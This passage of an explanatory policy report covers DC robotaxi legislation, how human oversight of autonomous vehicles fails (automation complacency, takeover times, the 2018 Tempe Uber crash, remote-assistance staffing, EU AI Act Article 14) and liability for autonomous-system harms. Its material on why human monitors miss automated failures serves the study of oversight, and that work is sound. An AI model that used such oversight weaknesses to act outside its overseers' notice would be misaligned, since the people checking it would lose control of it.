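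Allen offered displaced drivers retraining, paid for by a fee of 7.5 cents per mile and $750 per car. If 800 cars each drove as far as Waymo's cars do now, about 1,300 miles a week, the fees would raise about $4.8 million in the first year. A quarter of that would go to retraining, or about $370 for each of the 3,200 drivers, before the city deducted its costs. The Institute for Progress preferred cash to training because most drivers work part time and have varied needs, but the fund would be just as small if it paid cash. The revised bill also gave rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively, which could be worth more to those who kept working.

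Environmental and planning groups worried about empty cars, curb space and passengers leaving public transit. In *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections* (2026), James of the Sierra Club pointed out that the original bill told companies to "minimize" empty driving but set no enforceable limit. The Coalition for Smarter Growth's *Support for the B26-0684* cites a review of 26 studies in which shared autonomous vehicles increased city traffic by 5.3 percent. That estimate concerns wider adoption, so it doesn't contradict the tiny effect the Institute for Progress expects from a capped fleet. A fee on empty miles or a charge for driving at busy times would address the added traffic more directly than a stricter crash standard.

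The companies disagreed about the bill. Waymo objected mainly to the cap and seemed less concerned about the mileage fee, according to Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026). AutoTechInsight's *Uber opposes Washington, DC, robo-taxi bill over Waymo monopoly concerns* reports that Uber opposed the bill because it expected Waymo to gain an effective monopoly. That dispute is about market power, although each company also presented its position as good for the public.

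Disability advocates stood to gain at different times. Blind passengers could use robotaxis almost immediately, and there would be no driver to turn them away for having a guide dog, as some rideshare drivers do. But the American Foundation for the Blind reports that only 49 percent of blind people who had used an autonomous vehicle found it fully accessible. Some struggled to find the car or were dropped far from their destination. The foundation wanted the council to encourage deployment and require accessible apps, controls and emergency exits from the start.

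Wheelchair users faced a longer wait because the revised bill could have let companies operate without wheelchair-accessible robotaxis until 2032, unless one entered service elsewhere sooner. Davidson (2026) reports in *AAPD and DREDF Welcome D.C. Council’s First Vote on For-Hire Transportation Accessibility* that two national disability groups have since welcomed the council's first vote for a separate bill on access to for-hire transport. The council can therefore improve access to taxis and rideshares without first deciding whether to allow robotaxis.

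Pedestrians, unlike passengers, can't opt out of sharing the street with robotaxis or being filmed by them. James objected that the original bill did not address the privacy of people recorded by the cars' cameras and sensors. Metro DC DSA (2026), the local branch of the Democratic Socialists of America, opposed the surveillance and the control that a Silicon Valley company would have over any safety benefits. Fewer crashes would not resolve these objections, though limits on what companies may record and keep would resolve part of them. A city can't get every pedestrian's consent, so the closest substitute is a decision by its elected council, unless Congress passes a law that takes that decision away from the council.

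## What can human overseers do?

A person can oversee an autonomous system by approving its actions one at a time, watching it and stepping in, answering its requests for help, or reviewing its record afterward. People can do these jobs well when they have time to think, but they do badly when they must watch a reliable machine for hours and then act within seconds, as in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. Robotaxi companies now rely mainly on remote workers who answer requests for help from cars that still drive themselves.

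### Four kinds of oversight

| Kind of oversight | Time | Information | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | As long as the action can wait | The proposed action and the reasons for it | Judging the decision without the machine | To refuse |
| Supervising | Often a few seconds | A live view of the scene and of what the system will do next | Doing the task by hand | To take control at once |
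| Answering requests | Seconds or minutes, while the system stays safe | Camera views and the system's question | Local rules and the system's limits | To advise, or to send someone |
| Reviewing afterward | Hours or weeks | Full logs, including near misses | Investigation | To change the system or stop its use |

Hospitals are a good setting for human approval of a system's suggestions. Farrell and colleagues describe DAISY, a prototype triage system for emergency departments. It applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs and symptoms, then suggests diagnoses, tests and referrals. A clinician makes the final decision, and can inspect the rules behind a suggestion and has the training to reject it. A person could not approve a car's driving this way, because the car adjusts its steering and speed many times a second. Even when there is time, someone who sees hundreds of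 good suggestions may start to approve them without reading them. People who approve the actions of software agents may do the same.

In a Level 2 car or a test car with a safety driver, a person supervises the system constantly. If people instead answer requests for help, they don't have to watch constantly, but the system must detect when it needs help. A car that mistakes a closed freeway lane for an open one won't send a request. Reviewers can find such mistakes later in the logs, which won't prevent a first crash but may help prevent others.

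### Why people watch machines badly

In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person has to handle the hardest moments with less practice than someone who does the job by hand all day. Bainbridge also cited earlier research in which even motivated people could not keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the most spending on training.

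In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people catch an automated system's failures. Volunteers did two flight-simulator tasks by hand while a program monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught 82 percent of the program's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33 percent when it stayed constant. Researchers call this automation complacency, meaning that people monitor a system too little because it rarely fails.

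More recent experiments measure how long drivers take to resume control. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 of them in 2019 and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in particular conditions ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Many of those experiments simulated emergencies. In a 2017 simulator study without time pressure, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 2 and 26 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 600 feet in 6.1 seconds.

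Drivers may also drive poorly just after they take back the wheel. In a 2014 study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again.

Alarms can bring a driver's attention back, but drivers adapt to them. In 2024, IIHS reported on 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 feature. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles, and learned to respond just enough to stop the warnings from escalating.

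Better software can therefore make a supervised car more dangerous, and this risk remains until the software is good enough to need no supervisor. In a hypothetical example, a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99 percent of them, so one gets past the driver every 100,000 miles. If better software makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and catches just 80 percent, one gets past the driver every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

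### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Uber's automated driving system was driving the car, a modified Volvo SUV. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

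| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
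| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held back from braking |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

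Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent stops, so they made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before it could brake hard. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. If the software still could not avoid the crash within its braking limit after the delay, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

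Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera recorded the operator looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The last glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Most people can respond in that time, but with little to spare.

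About 19 minutes earlier, the car had sounded an alert that its automation was disengaging, and the same operator took control within three seconds. In the crash, the alarm sounded only a fifth of a second before impact. A distracted person can often respond to a warning, but Uber's design depended on the operator noticing the danger without one.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the video. Checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, so managers had good reason to check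 more often. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB also criticized Arizona's limited oversight of testing and noted that drugs had possibly impaired Herzberg's judgment. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company.

Uber then restored the second crew member and installed cameras that warned the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and limited test speeds to 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The software changes would have helped even if nobody was watching, whereas the cameras would have helped by keeping the operator attentive.

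### How remote assistance works

In February and March 2026, Aurora (2026) and six other companies answered written questions from Senator Edward Markey about their remote workers. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave the clearest account of a typical request. Its car detects something unusual, such as a blocked pickup area, and comes to a safe stop. It then sends a worker information about the scene and a proposed plan. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect and carries it out only if it calculates the move is safe. If the worker can't solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

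A Waymo car may keep driving while it requests confirmation from a worker, and Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before anyone answers. The worker then returns to a shared pool and takes the next request from any car, and nobody is assigned to watch a particular vehicle.

A remote driver steers and brakes through a live video link, so a short delay can cause a crash. At 30 mph, a car travels 13 feet in 300 milliseconds. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort, to move a car from a dangerous position. The driver can take over only when the car is stopped and can't exceed 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used it outside training.

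All seven companies say their cars can reject bad advice from remote workers, but *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites a case that weakens this assurance. The NTSB found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but rejecting a wrong answer is harder when the car requested help because its own software was uncertain.

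### What the companies disclose

| Company | Location of remote workers | Reported one-way delay | Shifts or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | 150 milliseconds in the US, 250 abroad | Typically nine-hour shifts; recertification every six months |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | About 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst | Extra training for new tools and areas |
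| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 milliseconds to the worker, 80 back | About 60 days of training |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds | Fatigue program; shift length not given |
| Aurora | Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas | Not given | 12-hour shifts |

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo declined to state an official ratio, and the fleet has since grown to 4,488. About half the workers are in the Philippines. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a more experienced Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, which handles collisions, towing and contact with police.

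All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help, and staffing figures are not enough to determine the rate. If Waymo's 70 workers were always busy, they could answer one request for about every 6 miles the fleet drove at a minute per request, or one a mile at ten seconds per request. Waymo argues that the number of requests reveals little about its cars because most need no answer. That is a fair objection, but Markey also asked how often a worker's input changed a car's plan. That figure would be much more informative, and Waymo withheld it too.

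The extra tenth of a second of delay to the Philippines matters little for remote assistance, because the whole exchange takes seconds and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime. The senator's office treats the delay as a serious risk, but local knowledge is a better reason for concern. Waymo's workers in the Philippines hold Philippine driver's licenses, and Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. The senator's office did not establish whether the worker in the school bus case was overseas, so we can't tell from that incident whether the training is adequate.

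In 2025, outside auditors from TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's remote centers and confirmed that its practices matched an industry guide, but they did not publish response times during a surge. No federal standard sets minimum staffing or training for these centers. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey wants federal oversight of the work.

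### Passengers who don't wake up

Remote workers also look after passengers, a task in which their physical absence matters more than any network delay. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo in Los Angeles. A remote worker tried repeatedly to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after his six-minute trip had ended.

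Austin recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping Waymo passengers in the company's first nine months there, about one every three days. A taxi driver could shake a sleeping passenger's shoulder, but a remote worker has only speakers and an interior camera. Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports that Austin dispatchers treat a case as a possible heart attack if the worker can't tell what condition the passenger is in.

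The 911 calls are a sensible precaution, because waiting could kill a passenger who is seriously ill. But when the passenger is only asleep, an ambulance crew comes to wake someone a driver could have woken in a few seconds. A company could send its own staff to passengers who seem to be asleep, but it would need enough of them nearby to arrive quickly. It would still have to call 911 whenever it was unsure.

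### When every car needs help at once

The number of workers busy at a given moment is the number of cars multiplied by how often each car requests help and by how long each request takes. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, each car makes one request an hour on an ordinary day, and each request occupies a worker for one minute. When a power cut turns off the traffic lights, each car makes a request every ten minutes, and each request takes three minutes because the intersections are confusing.

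| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 50 | 300 |
| Minutes per request | 1 | 3 |
| Workers needed | 50 | 900 |

The company needs some spare capacity even on an ordinary day, because requests arrive unevenly. With 60 workers, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of less than a second. But in the power cut, those 60 workers can answer only 20 requests a minute. After ten minutes, all 3,000 cars have sent a request and the workers have dealt with 200.

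Waymo's remote staff faced this kind of surge during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Employing 900 people for such a day would leave about 850 idle the rest of the time. Zoox says it can call in more workers, move requests to another center or reduce the number of available robotaxis. Those measures help with a gradual rise in requests, but they can't multiply the staff by 18 in a few minutes or remove cars that are already stuck, so reducing how much help the cars need would make a much bigger difference.

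### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and managing road traffic. The oversight measures must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The developer builds some into the product, and the organization using it may have to carry out others.

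As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and detect unexpected behavior
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that brings it to a safe state

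For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The Act largely exempts cars because they have their own approval law, but the European Commission must take Article 14 into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components under that law. The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

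Article 14 covers most of the needs in the first table, including information, skill and authority. It is weaker on time, because it sets no minimum warning period and no standard for how often an overseer must catch a failure. It addresses overreliance by requiring that overseers be made aware of it. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found in a 2010 review that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it, so awareness alone is unlikely to be enough.

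### Does a human in the loop make a system safe?

The argument for keeping a person in the loop is that people and machines make different mistakes, so one can catch what the other misses. That is sometimes true. A clinician may notice that a patient looks much sicker than the recorded symptoms suggest, and safety drivers have prevented crashes during road tests. But the benefit depends on whether the person can do the job in the time available.

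The Uber operator could override the software at any moment, had three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times with the automation on. On paper, that arrangement would meet much of Article 14. It failed because the operator was not watching and the car gave almost no warning. A regulator could ask a company to stage failures without notice and measure how often its overseers respond in time. These tests would be safer in a simulator, though people may pay more attention there than on a long night shift.

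A requirement for human oversight can do harm if it helps a poor system gain approval. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies require. He wanted agencies to show that a system is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works before they use the system.

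The alternative is to design systems that stay safe when help comes late or not at all. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe, for example by pulling off the freeway, if a remote worker doesn't respond for any reason. Zoox says its robotaxis can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection. With this approach, a slow response delays the trip but doesn't cause a collision, and the developer is responsible for the hardest situations instead of the worker on shift.

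Markey's office objects that this assumes a car can always find a safe place to stop without guidance. The objection is strongest on a crowded road, where a stopped car blocks others. A company therefore needs people close enough to move its cars, even if the cars never need a person to prevent a crash. In early 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. According to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026), a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes, and the ambulance found another route.

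## Who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm?

When an autonomous system injures someone, the victim's chance of compensation depends heavily on where the injury happens. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist in Germany, the cyclist can collect from an insurer without proving that anyone made a mistake. In most American states, the same cyclist would have to prove that a company was careless or that its product was defective. American courts have few precedents for such cases, because robotaxi companies settled the best-known ones. The $243 million verdict against Tesla in 2025 concerned a car that its driver had to supervise, rather than a robotaxi.

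### Negligence, product liability and vicarious liability

Most injury claims fall under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they wrongly cause. To win a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person or company would have, and caused the injury through that failure. This is easy to prove when a driver hits a cyclist while reading a text message. With a robotaxi, the careless act may have happened months earlier in an office, when an engineer trained the software on too few pictures of cyclists at dusk or a manager approved a release despite poor test results. The cyclist has to find that decision in the company's records and show that a reasonable company would have decided differently.

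Under strict product liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A camera that a worker wired incorrectly has a manufacturing defect. Software that often mistakes cyclists for signs has a design defect, and a Level 2 car whose manual never tells the owner to watch the road has a warning defect.

Design defects are usually the hardest to prove. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida courts use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the victim has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. For a perception error, that usually means paying experts to examine the software. If the claim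 is worth $60,000 and the experts charge $150,000, few lawyers would take the case.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work. If a bakery's delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist has to prove only that the driver was negligent and was doing the job at the time. The bakery must then pay, even if it chose, trained and supervised the driver perfectly.

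### The responsibility gap and the liability gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a responsibility gap, where no one is fairly to blame for an accident, from a liability gap, where the law makes no one compensate the victim.

On their account, people deserve moral blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and understood what was likely to happen. Learned software can reduce both. Suppose engineers test a detector thoroughly, but a rare combination of low sun and a reflective jacket still makes it miss a cyclist. They did not choose that behavior and had no reasonable way to foresee it. But ignorance that comes from carelessness is no excuse, which narrows the responsibility gap. Uber's engineers, for example, could easily have foreseen that people would cross away from a crosswalk, but the software in the Tempe crash made no allowance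 for it.

The liability gap appears when the bakery replaces its driver with an automated van. Software is not a legal person, so it can't commit a tort, and without a tort the bakery can't be vicariously liable. The cyclist can still sue the bakery for its own negligence, but that claim will usually fail if the bakery followed the manufacturer's instructions.

The cyclist could sue the van's manufacturer instead, but Burton and colleagues consider British product liability law too weak to close the gap. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably doesn't cover software unless it comes on a physical medium, such as a disc. A manufacturer can also escape liability if the defect arose after it supplied the product, or if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

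This gap can reward a business for choosing the more dangerous option. Suppose the bakery's human drivers cause $10,000 of harm a year, and the bakery pays for all of it. Automated vans would cause $15,000 of harm a year, but victims could recover only $3,000 of it from the bakery. The bakery would save $7,000 a year in claims by switching to the vans. Burton and colleagues therefore want tort law to be "tech neutral", favoring a new technology only when that technology is safer. They propose treating the system as a person only to make the business that uses it pay as an employer would.

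Either gap can exist without the other. An insurer may have to pay for a crash that nobody could have foreseen, which leaves no liability gap even though no one is to blame. A company may knowingly release faulty software and go bankrupt before its victims can collect. The question also arises outside driving. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ, and calls for clearer liability rules for robots.

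### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, blame often falls on the nearest human operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the criticism afterward focused on the pilots, although the autopilot had disconnected suddenly and left them with confusing information.

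The criminal case after the Tempe crash fits this pattern. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The next year, a grand jury indicted the test car's operator for negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator was at fault, because watching a television show while supervising a test car is dangerous. But Uber's managers had cut the crew from two people to one and switched off the car's original emergency braking, and none of them faced charges. Criminal law makes this outcome likely because a prosecutor has to prove a particular defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a company's bad decision may involve dozens of people. A civil court can divide fault by percentages, so it can more easily hold both the operator and the company liable.

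### One crash under four sets of rules

Suppose a robotaxi turns right at dusk and hits a cyclist who is riding straight ahead beside it. The software mistook the cyclist for a roadside sign. The cyclist breaks a hip and suffers $200,000 of harm, including medical bills, lost pay and pain. The bicycle had no lights, so a court puts 20 percent of the fault on the cyclist.

| Rules | Who pays | What the cyclist must prove |
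|---|---|---|
| Typical US state | The company, if the claim succeeds | Negligence, or a defect that caused the injury |
| Britain's 2018 Act | The vehicle's insurer | The vehicle was driving itself and caused the accident |
| Germany | The vehicle's keeper, through its insurer | The injury came from the vehicle's operation |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer of the car or software | A defect that caused the injury, though the court may presume it |

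In the United States, the cyclist would probably claim both negligence and a design defect. A human driver who made the same turn would have broken a traffic law, which is strong evidence of negligence. Some states name the company as the driver for traffic offenses, but that doesn't always determine who owes a duty of care in a civil case. The cyclist's lawyer can demand the car's logs and test records before trial, which can strengthen the cyclist's case and gives the company a reason to settle.

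If the claim succeeds, the cyclist receives $160,000 in most states. But in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, a victim who is even slightly at fault can generally recover nothing. A company's ability to pay is less of a concern, at least in California, which requires operators of driverless cars to show they can cover $5 million in damages.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first. The cyclist doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's fault, though the award still falls to $160,000 because of the missing lights. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software developer. It will face the same difficulty in proving a defect, but it has experts and can spread the cost over many claims. If the vehicle is uninsured because it belongs to a public body exempt from the duty to insure, that body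 pays instead.

The British rule covers only vehicles that the government has recognized as able to drive themselves. Burton and colleagues call it an ad hoc solution because it does not help someone injured by a delivery drone or a hospital robot. A hospital could therefore still reduce its liability by replacing a porter with a robot.

Germany has held keepers of motor vehicles strictly liable since 1909. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle for their own benefit, usually its owner, so here the keeper would be the robotaxi company. The company can escape liability only in narrow circumstances, such as an extraordinary outside event, and a perception error doesn't qualify. The cyclist can claim directly from the company's insurer. German law caps the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per accident when a vehicle drives itself, twice the usual limit.

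A 2021 German law also requires each driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely approve maneuvers or switch off the automated driving. Supervisors are liable only for their own fault, so the cyclist has no claim against a supervisor who had no part in the turn. If the supervisor carelessly approved it, the insurance that the vehicle's keeper must carry for them pays. This makes the supervisor less likely to become a moral crumple zone, at least financially.

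### The new European rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that enter the market from December 9, 2026, adds a claim against the manufacturer. Covington (2025) explains that the directive covers software and AI and lets victims recover for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount. The victim still has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier when the evidence is inside a company's computers.

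To sue the developer, the cyclist would first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a witness's video and medical records. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant logs and test results. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that courts can also require the developer to present this evidence in an understandable form, which may mean organizing it for the case. If the developer refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

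The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove but the cyclist has shown that they are likely. The developer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the software identified the cyclist correctly and that a deep pothole threw the bicycle into the car.

The directive closes two of the gaps that Burton and colleagues found in the British law, which was based on the EU's old rules. It treats software as a product however the customer receives it. It also keeps a manufacturer liable for defects that arise after the sale if they result from software updates it controls or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but member states may drop this defense in some circumstances.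 Finland, for example, plans to continue excluding it.

In Germany, the cyclist would probably still claim from the keeper's insurer because that is simpler. The insurer could then use the directive to recover the cost from the developer, which would give the developer a financial incentive to fix the software.

By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the EU Product Liability Directive into national law, according to Reed Smith. Twelve other member states had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest ahead, and seven had taken only initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), countries are likely to differ on some procedural requirements, and court decisions that clarify the rules are likely to take some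 time.

If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, the cyclist generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so the old national law applies until the country replaces it. Judges must still interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. Robotaxis already on the market also remain under the old rules, unless a later change is substantial enough to make the car legally a new product.

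The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped victims sue for negligence, including when the defendant was a business that used an AI system rather than made it. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person injured by a delivery robot can therefore use the new Product Liability Directive against the robot's manufacturer, but a negligence claim against the shop that runs it still depends on national law.

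### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 driving feature, on a mostly unlit two-lane road. The software limited its own speed there to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, the car displayed a notice that its cruise control would not brake.

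McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked SUV, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. It drove through the intersection and hit the SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

The evidence against McGee was strong. McGee admitted to looking down and to knowing that drivers had to stop for signs themselves. But there was also evidence that Tesla had failed to prevent foreseeable misuse. Tesla told owners in the manual to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, yet its software allowed it on this road. In three months, the car had shut McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. McGee often got around this by putting the car in park, shifting back into drive and switching Autopilot on again.

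The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The Chamber of Commerce objects that these features were not standard in 2019 and that extra braking could cause rear-end crashes. The objection is partly persuasive for braking, because braking for a false alarm is dangerous, but it is much weaker for the road restriction, because Tesla's software already distinguished this road from a highway when it set the speed limit.

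In August 2025, the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. The victims' losses came to about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. McGee had already settled. Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

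The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, 2026). Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that the Constitution bars punitive damages in this case from exceeding compensatory damages. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, the amount Tesla owes will depend on which limit on punitive damages the court accepts.

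| Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|
| $200 million, as the jury decided | $243 million |
| Three times compensation, the states' fallback request | $170 million |
| Equal to compensation, the foundation's proposed limit | $85 million |
| None | $43 million |

The foundation mainly argues that strict liability requires no fault, whereas punitive damages require fault close to a crime, so a jury might punish a company that merely sold a defective product. The distinction is sound, but Tesla's record of McGee's 23 lockouts is evidence of more than a hidden defect, because the company knew about this kind of misuse and left an easy way around its own safeguard. The trial judge also sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for deliberate violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' lawyers did not exist.

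The verdict may be less useful to injured Tesla drivers than to bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that a driver with 67 percent of the fault would recover nothing in most states. California juries also sided with Tesla in two Autopilot cases in 2023. A robotaxi company would be in a worse position than Tesla was, because it has no driver to share the fault. In the Key Largo case, the share of the losses assigned to the driver, McGee, was about $86 million.

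### Claims against robotaxi companies

The early claims against companies developing driverless cars ended in settlements. In 2018, the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson sued General Motors, alleging that one of its Cruise test cars had moved into his path in San Francisco and knocked him down. He claimed that the car itself had driven negligently. The case could have tested whether a computer can owe a duty of care, but the parties settled. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the Tempe crash.

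Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to settle with the pedestrian its driverless car dragged in 2023. The settlement gave the victim money much sooner than years of appeals would have, but it set no legal precedent. Cruise also admitted to filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

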